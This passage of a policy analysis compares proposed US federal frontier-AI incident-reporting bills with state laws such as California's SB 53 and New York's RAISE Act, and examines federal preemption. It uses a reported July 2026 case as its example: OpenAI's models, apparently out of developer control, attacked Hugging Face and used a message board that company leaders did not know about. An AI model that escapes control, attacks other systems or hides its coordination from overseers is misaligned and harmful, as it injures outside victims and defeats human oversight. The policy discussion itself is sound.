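If the reporting period started on 19 or 20 July, both reports would have been due after OpenAI's public announcement and would have given the government no earlier notice. If it started on 5 July, the FRONTIER report would have been due the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Under FRONTIER, the reporting period starts when a developer learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under Moran's bill, it starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that one has. A company can't wait for certainty under either bill, but neither explains whose knowledge counts. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the models' message board, although another team had seen activity on it in May. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs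 as known to the company, so Commerce could argue that the period started in May. OpenAI could reply that nobody had yet understood what the team had seen. This dispute matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 7 days, because the possible starting dates are almost two months apart.

### Should the public be able to report?

Hugging Face could not have filed a report under Moran's bill, which sets up a system for developers only. FRONTIER would let any "member of the public", which presumably includes companies, report a critical safety incident confidentially. Commerce "shall" review each report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public.

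The breach is a good argument for letting outsiders report incidents. The victim found the attack before the developer knew that its own models were responsible, and had already gone to the local police, Booth reported. If the victim had also reported it to Commerce on 16 July, officials would have known about the attack several days before OpenAI's announcement and could have asked the leading developers whether any of them recognised it. Outside reports would also help Commerce check developers' accounts and find incidents that developers miss or choose not to disclose.

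The main argument against a public reporting channel is volume. NIST already cannot keep up with the software vulnerabilities that specialists submit, and a public channel on AI would also attract reports from people who have had a strange conversation with a chatbot. Some reports would be malicious, and a few would come from competitors. Outsiders would also find the form hard to complete, because FRONTIER requires every reporter to explain why the event is a critical safety incident. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but did not know whose models they were, whether those models passed the computing threshold, or whether a developer had lost control of them.

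It is therefore sensible to let officials ignore some reports, but "may review" is too broad because it would let them leave a victim's report unopened. Congress could require officials to screen every public report quickly and fully review those from apparent victims and developers' own staff. It could also stop requiring outsiders to explain how the event fits a legal definition. The screening and reviews would cost money, and FRONTIER authorises none for reading reports. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Commerce centre that was to receive them.

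### Is computing power the right threshold?

FRONTIER's 10²⁶ threshold has a serious problem, because computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The bill's reporting duty covers only incidents involving a *frontier model*, not every incident at a company that has trained one. If a capable model trained with less computing power escaped from a test and attacked another company, its developer would not have to report it. Obernolte said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the bill would miss any advanced model trained efficiently enough to stay under the threshold.

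FRONTIER would let Commerce raise the computing-power threshold but not lower it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* likewise mentions only increases. The bill requires officials to set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But such algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to do that.

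Computing power has advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. FRONTIER counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A capability threshold requires someone to test the model and judge the results, and developers would dispute the judgement.

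Moran's bill would give Commerce 180 days to set the thresholds, which could cover a small but dangerous model, or a company that modified someone else's model until it met a threshold. But no developer would have to report anything until Commerce had finished, and the department never finished its 2024 rule. A safer design would apply a computing threshold from the first day and let Commerce add models below it. A smaller fix would be to let officials lower FRONTIER's threshold, though one low enough to cover every dangerous model would also cover many harmless ones.

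### Could anyone check the reports?

Another objection to FRONTIER, and a mostly correct one, is that Commerce would collect reports without the power to investigate them. Commerce would have to review a developer's report, but it could not subpoena documents or question engineers about what the report left out. The Attorney General could sue a company for breaking the reporting rules and obtain records through the court, but that helps only if someone already suspects a breach.

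The largest companies are the exception. After a critical safety incident, FRONTIER would let Commerce order a new assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed outside organisation would do the assessment, with access to the company's unredacted records and staff. OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. It voluntarily let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the July breach. Under FRONTIER, officials could require a similar investigation, but not of a small developer that had an identical breach.

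Moran's bill is stronger here because Commerce could demand records, take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. Formally, it could use these powers only to check whether a developer had complied with the bill. But a report would have to describe the known causes of an incident and the safeguards that failed, so checking whether it was complete would involve much of the same work as investigating the incident.

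Officials would also need people inside the company to tell them when a report was missing or wrong, and neither bill protects employees who do. The June draft included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but FRONTIER left it out. Someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the models' behaviour in May could have used FRONTIER's confidential channel. But when only a few people know about a problem, their employer can often guess who reported it, and the state attorneys general who opted in would also receive the report. Restoring the draft's section on retaliation would be the simplest repair to the bill.

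## How has federal policy moved since 2025, and what would preemption do to state reporting laws?

Much of FRONTIER's reporting section comes from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could end these state duties through *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The White House and several members of Congress have been pursuing preemption since 2025.

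### What the state laws require

Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents, but, as under FRONTIER, officials only have to review reports from developers. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and the first anonymised annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

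California's definition of an incident is narrower than FRONTIER's. In California, stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the breach did not qualify under California's loss-of-control category.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but its duties start on 1 January 2027. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the June 2026 federal draft appeared.

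SB 53 also lets developers meet California's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that opts for the designated standard breaks state law if it doesn't follow it. The standard need not require any reports to California. So Congress could spare developers a duplicate report to California without preempting state law, provided the state office designated the federal standard.

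### The White House's campaign

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order on which Commerce's proposed reporting rule depended. No state had a frontier AI reporting law at the time.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was fairly mild. Besides the AI-ISAC, it recommended adding AI to CISA's incident-response playbooks and encouraging companies to share information about AI vulnerabilities. None of this was compulsory. The plan would have steered federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, but it also recommended that the federal government not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

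By December the administration was much less accommodating. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, set up a team of Justice Department lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

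The December order also required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal standard for AI model reporting and disclosure that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates communications networks, and Congress has never clearly given it power over AI models, so any such standard would have been easy to challenge in court.

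Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal them. An order can direct federal lawyers to sue and can attach conditions to some grants, but only a court or Congress can displace state laws.

On 20 March 2026, the White House released a four-page legislative framework that called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". State reporting requirements for frontier developers were among the chief targets, according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. The framework would have put obligations on developers only in child safety, so no federal incident reporting would have replaced the state requirements. Just Security also objected that "undue burden" has no settled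 meaning in preemption law. When courts apply the phrase to interstate commerce, they weigh a law's burden against its local benefits, but the framework included no such balancing. A reporting law could therefore be preempted for the burden it put on developers, however useful the reports were.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 instead set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These reviews may catch a dangerous model before release, but they don't replace reports of failures afterwards, and developers can decline to take part.

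The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) joined in on 1 July, when its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. The statement used Colorado's AI Act as its example, though that act covered high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier incidents. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced the act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its law, but it mostly hasn't stopped other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

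### What Congress has tried to displace

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal incident reporting in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all state regulation of AI, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Yes |
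| FRONTIER, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Yes |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws on those subjects that protect people less than the federal one | Yes |

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. It would have barred even state laws compatible with federal law, as Hung (2026) pointed out, and put no federal oversight in their place. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Had it passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but the annual defence bill passed without the preemption language.

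The June 2026 draft was the first of these proposals to offer a federal reporting duty in exchange for preemption. Its sponsors said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive non-public information and would share enforcement with the Justice Department. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called this cooperative federalism, with several enforcers so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

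Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause for FRONTIER but dropped its three-year limit, so the bill would preempt fewer laws for longer. The consumer group Public Knowledge, an early critic, came to support the bill, according to Trahan's office.

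Moran's reporting bill has no general preemption clause. Developers would have the inconvenience of reporting to both Commerce and the states, but states would keep their own reporting requirements while Commerce got its system working.

Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that the bill's threshold for catastrophe matched FRONTIER's. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, the company conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework the same month.

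### How far FRONTIER's clause reaches

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in its three subject areas. The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the act passes, which would leave SB 53 in force, or obligations beyond the federal ones, which would let a state keep a duty that matched Commerce's. The sponsors evidently intended neither, because their section-by-section summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A judge who gives more weight to the text than to the summary might still adopt one of those readings.

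A more serious problem is that the ban on state laws covers far more companies than the federal reporting duty. Commerce would receive reports only from developers above the 10²⁶ threshold. But for preemption, an "artificial intelligence developer" is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. If a company below the threshold lost control of a dangerous model, FRONTIER would not require a report, and no state could require one.

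The same mismatch affects what counts as an incident. The federal duty covers four serious events, but the ban extends to state reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including any material failure of a safeguard. A state could still require the gas company whose chatbot told a customer to relight her pilot light to report the advice, because the company only deploys the model. The state could not require a report from the firm that trained the model, though only that firm might know that a dozen other companies' chatbots give the same advice.

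Carson raised a version of this worry in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, warning that drafting flaws could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. FRONTIER does make substantial exceptions for general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children and states' own purchasing rules. A law requiring any company to notify people whose data it has leaked would survive, because it does not single out AI developers. California's protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive too, since the clause concerns reports by developers, not by their employees. But except where children are at risk, none of the exceptions clearly saves a state law that requires model developers to report ordinary safety failures. The simplest fix would be to limit the ban to the companies and incidents that the federal duty covers.

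### The case for one rule

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, presented the bill as a single national framework based on risk. The argument for a single framework has merit for incident reporting. Without preemption, a developer that lost control of a model in 2027 might owe reports to California, New York, Illinois and the Commerce Department. Each law has its own definition and deadline, so the company's lawyers would spend the first days of an emergency working out which events count in which state. State and federal officials might then receive inconsistent accounts of the same event.

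A federal duty could also be stronger than the state duty it replaced. On the contents of the duty alone, FRONTIER is stronger than California's SB 53. It sets a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days, and it covers stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

The industry's headline estimate of the gains from preemption has little bearing on reporting laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that preemption would improve the federal budget by roughly $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects, on its own assumptions, from faster AI adoption. In the same analysis, the group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Very few of them require reports of frontier incidents, and a few extra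 reports a year would hardly slow AI adoption nationwide.

California's equivalence clause already lets developers avoid most of the duplicate reporting there. If New York and Illinois had the same clause, a developer could meet federal and state requirements with one federal report, and the state duties would remain as a fallback if Commerce stopped doing its job.

### What could go wrong in Washington

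Critics of preemption usually argue that states would lose working duties before a federal one exists. Carson pointed out that FRONTIER would preempt state laws immediately, although the market for outside assessors would take years to set up. The gap should be shorter for incident reports, because Commerce would have 180 days to open its reporting channel. Until then, developers would have no federal channel for most incidents, and states could not enforce their own laws. Commerce could also miss that deadline, since it never finished its 2024 reporting rule. It is hard to judge how much the public would lose in the meantime until California publishes its first summary of the reports it has received.

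State attorneys general are meant to be a backstop, since they could opt in to receive reports and sue developers that failed to file them. But they would opt in "pursuant to the regulations" that Commerce issues, and under another clause Commerce "may" issue those regulations but does not have to. If Commerce wanted to keep the states out, it could decline to issue them, and the attorneys general would then have to argue in court that they could opt in anyway.

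A court might also strike down the federal duty but leave the ban on state duties in place. FRONTIER has no severability clause, the provision that tells judges what to do with the rest of an act if they strike down one part. Judges normally try to save the rest. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the remaining provisions stand unless they cannot function alone or Congress evidently would not have passed them without the invalid part. A ban on state reporting laws can function alone, so its survival would depend on whether Congress would have passed it without the federal duty.

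The sponsors' summary should help the states. It describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions that the act takes over, which implies that the ban makes sense only alongside the federal duties. The states could also cite *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate private companies but cannot order states not to legislate. A ban on state rules without any federal duties would look more like such an order. Developers would answer that Congress can also give companies a right to be free of state rules, as it did for airlines in 1978. It isn't obvious who would win, and a lawsuit could take years.

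Severability is a real gap in the drafting, but delay or neglect at Commerce is more likely to result in neither a federal reporting duty nor a state one. The most obvious challenge to a reporting duty is that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. If that argument defeated the federal duty, it would probably defeat the state duties too, so preemption would make little difference to the states. The severability gap matters only if the federal duty fails for a purely federal reason, such as a defect in how Congress gave Commerce its powers, and courts often repair such defects without cancelling the duties themselves.

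Congress could deal with all of these failures by adding one sentence to limit the ban on state reporting laws, so that it applies only while the federal duty is in force and Commerce is accepting reports and sharing them with the states.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of FRONTIER with "floor preemption", which would preempt state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups had asked for a federal floor that left states free to go further. Public Knowledge signed that letter despite backing FRONTIER.

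A federal floor would remove most of the objections to the July version, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than FRONTIER's 72 hours, and California's public-records exemption might encourage developers to report more fully or might only keep information from the public. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, California might lose only its deadline, but if they compared whole laws, the result could depend on how much a judge valued whistleblower protection. Industry would also get less of the uniformity it wanted, since any state could still add a stricter requirement.

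On the same day as Trahan's outline, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill the new Congress passes must also survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Trump has spent a year trying to get rid of state AI laws and may see little reason to sign a bill that protects the strictest of them. Democrats also have little reason to give up state laws for a federal duty that this administration would enforce.

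Meanwhile, the states are writing the rules in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. New York's 72-hour deadline will take effect on 1 January unless Congress acts in the next few weeks.
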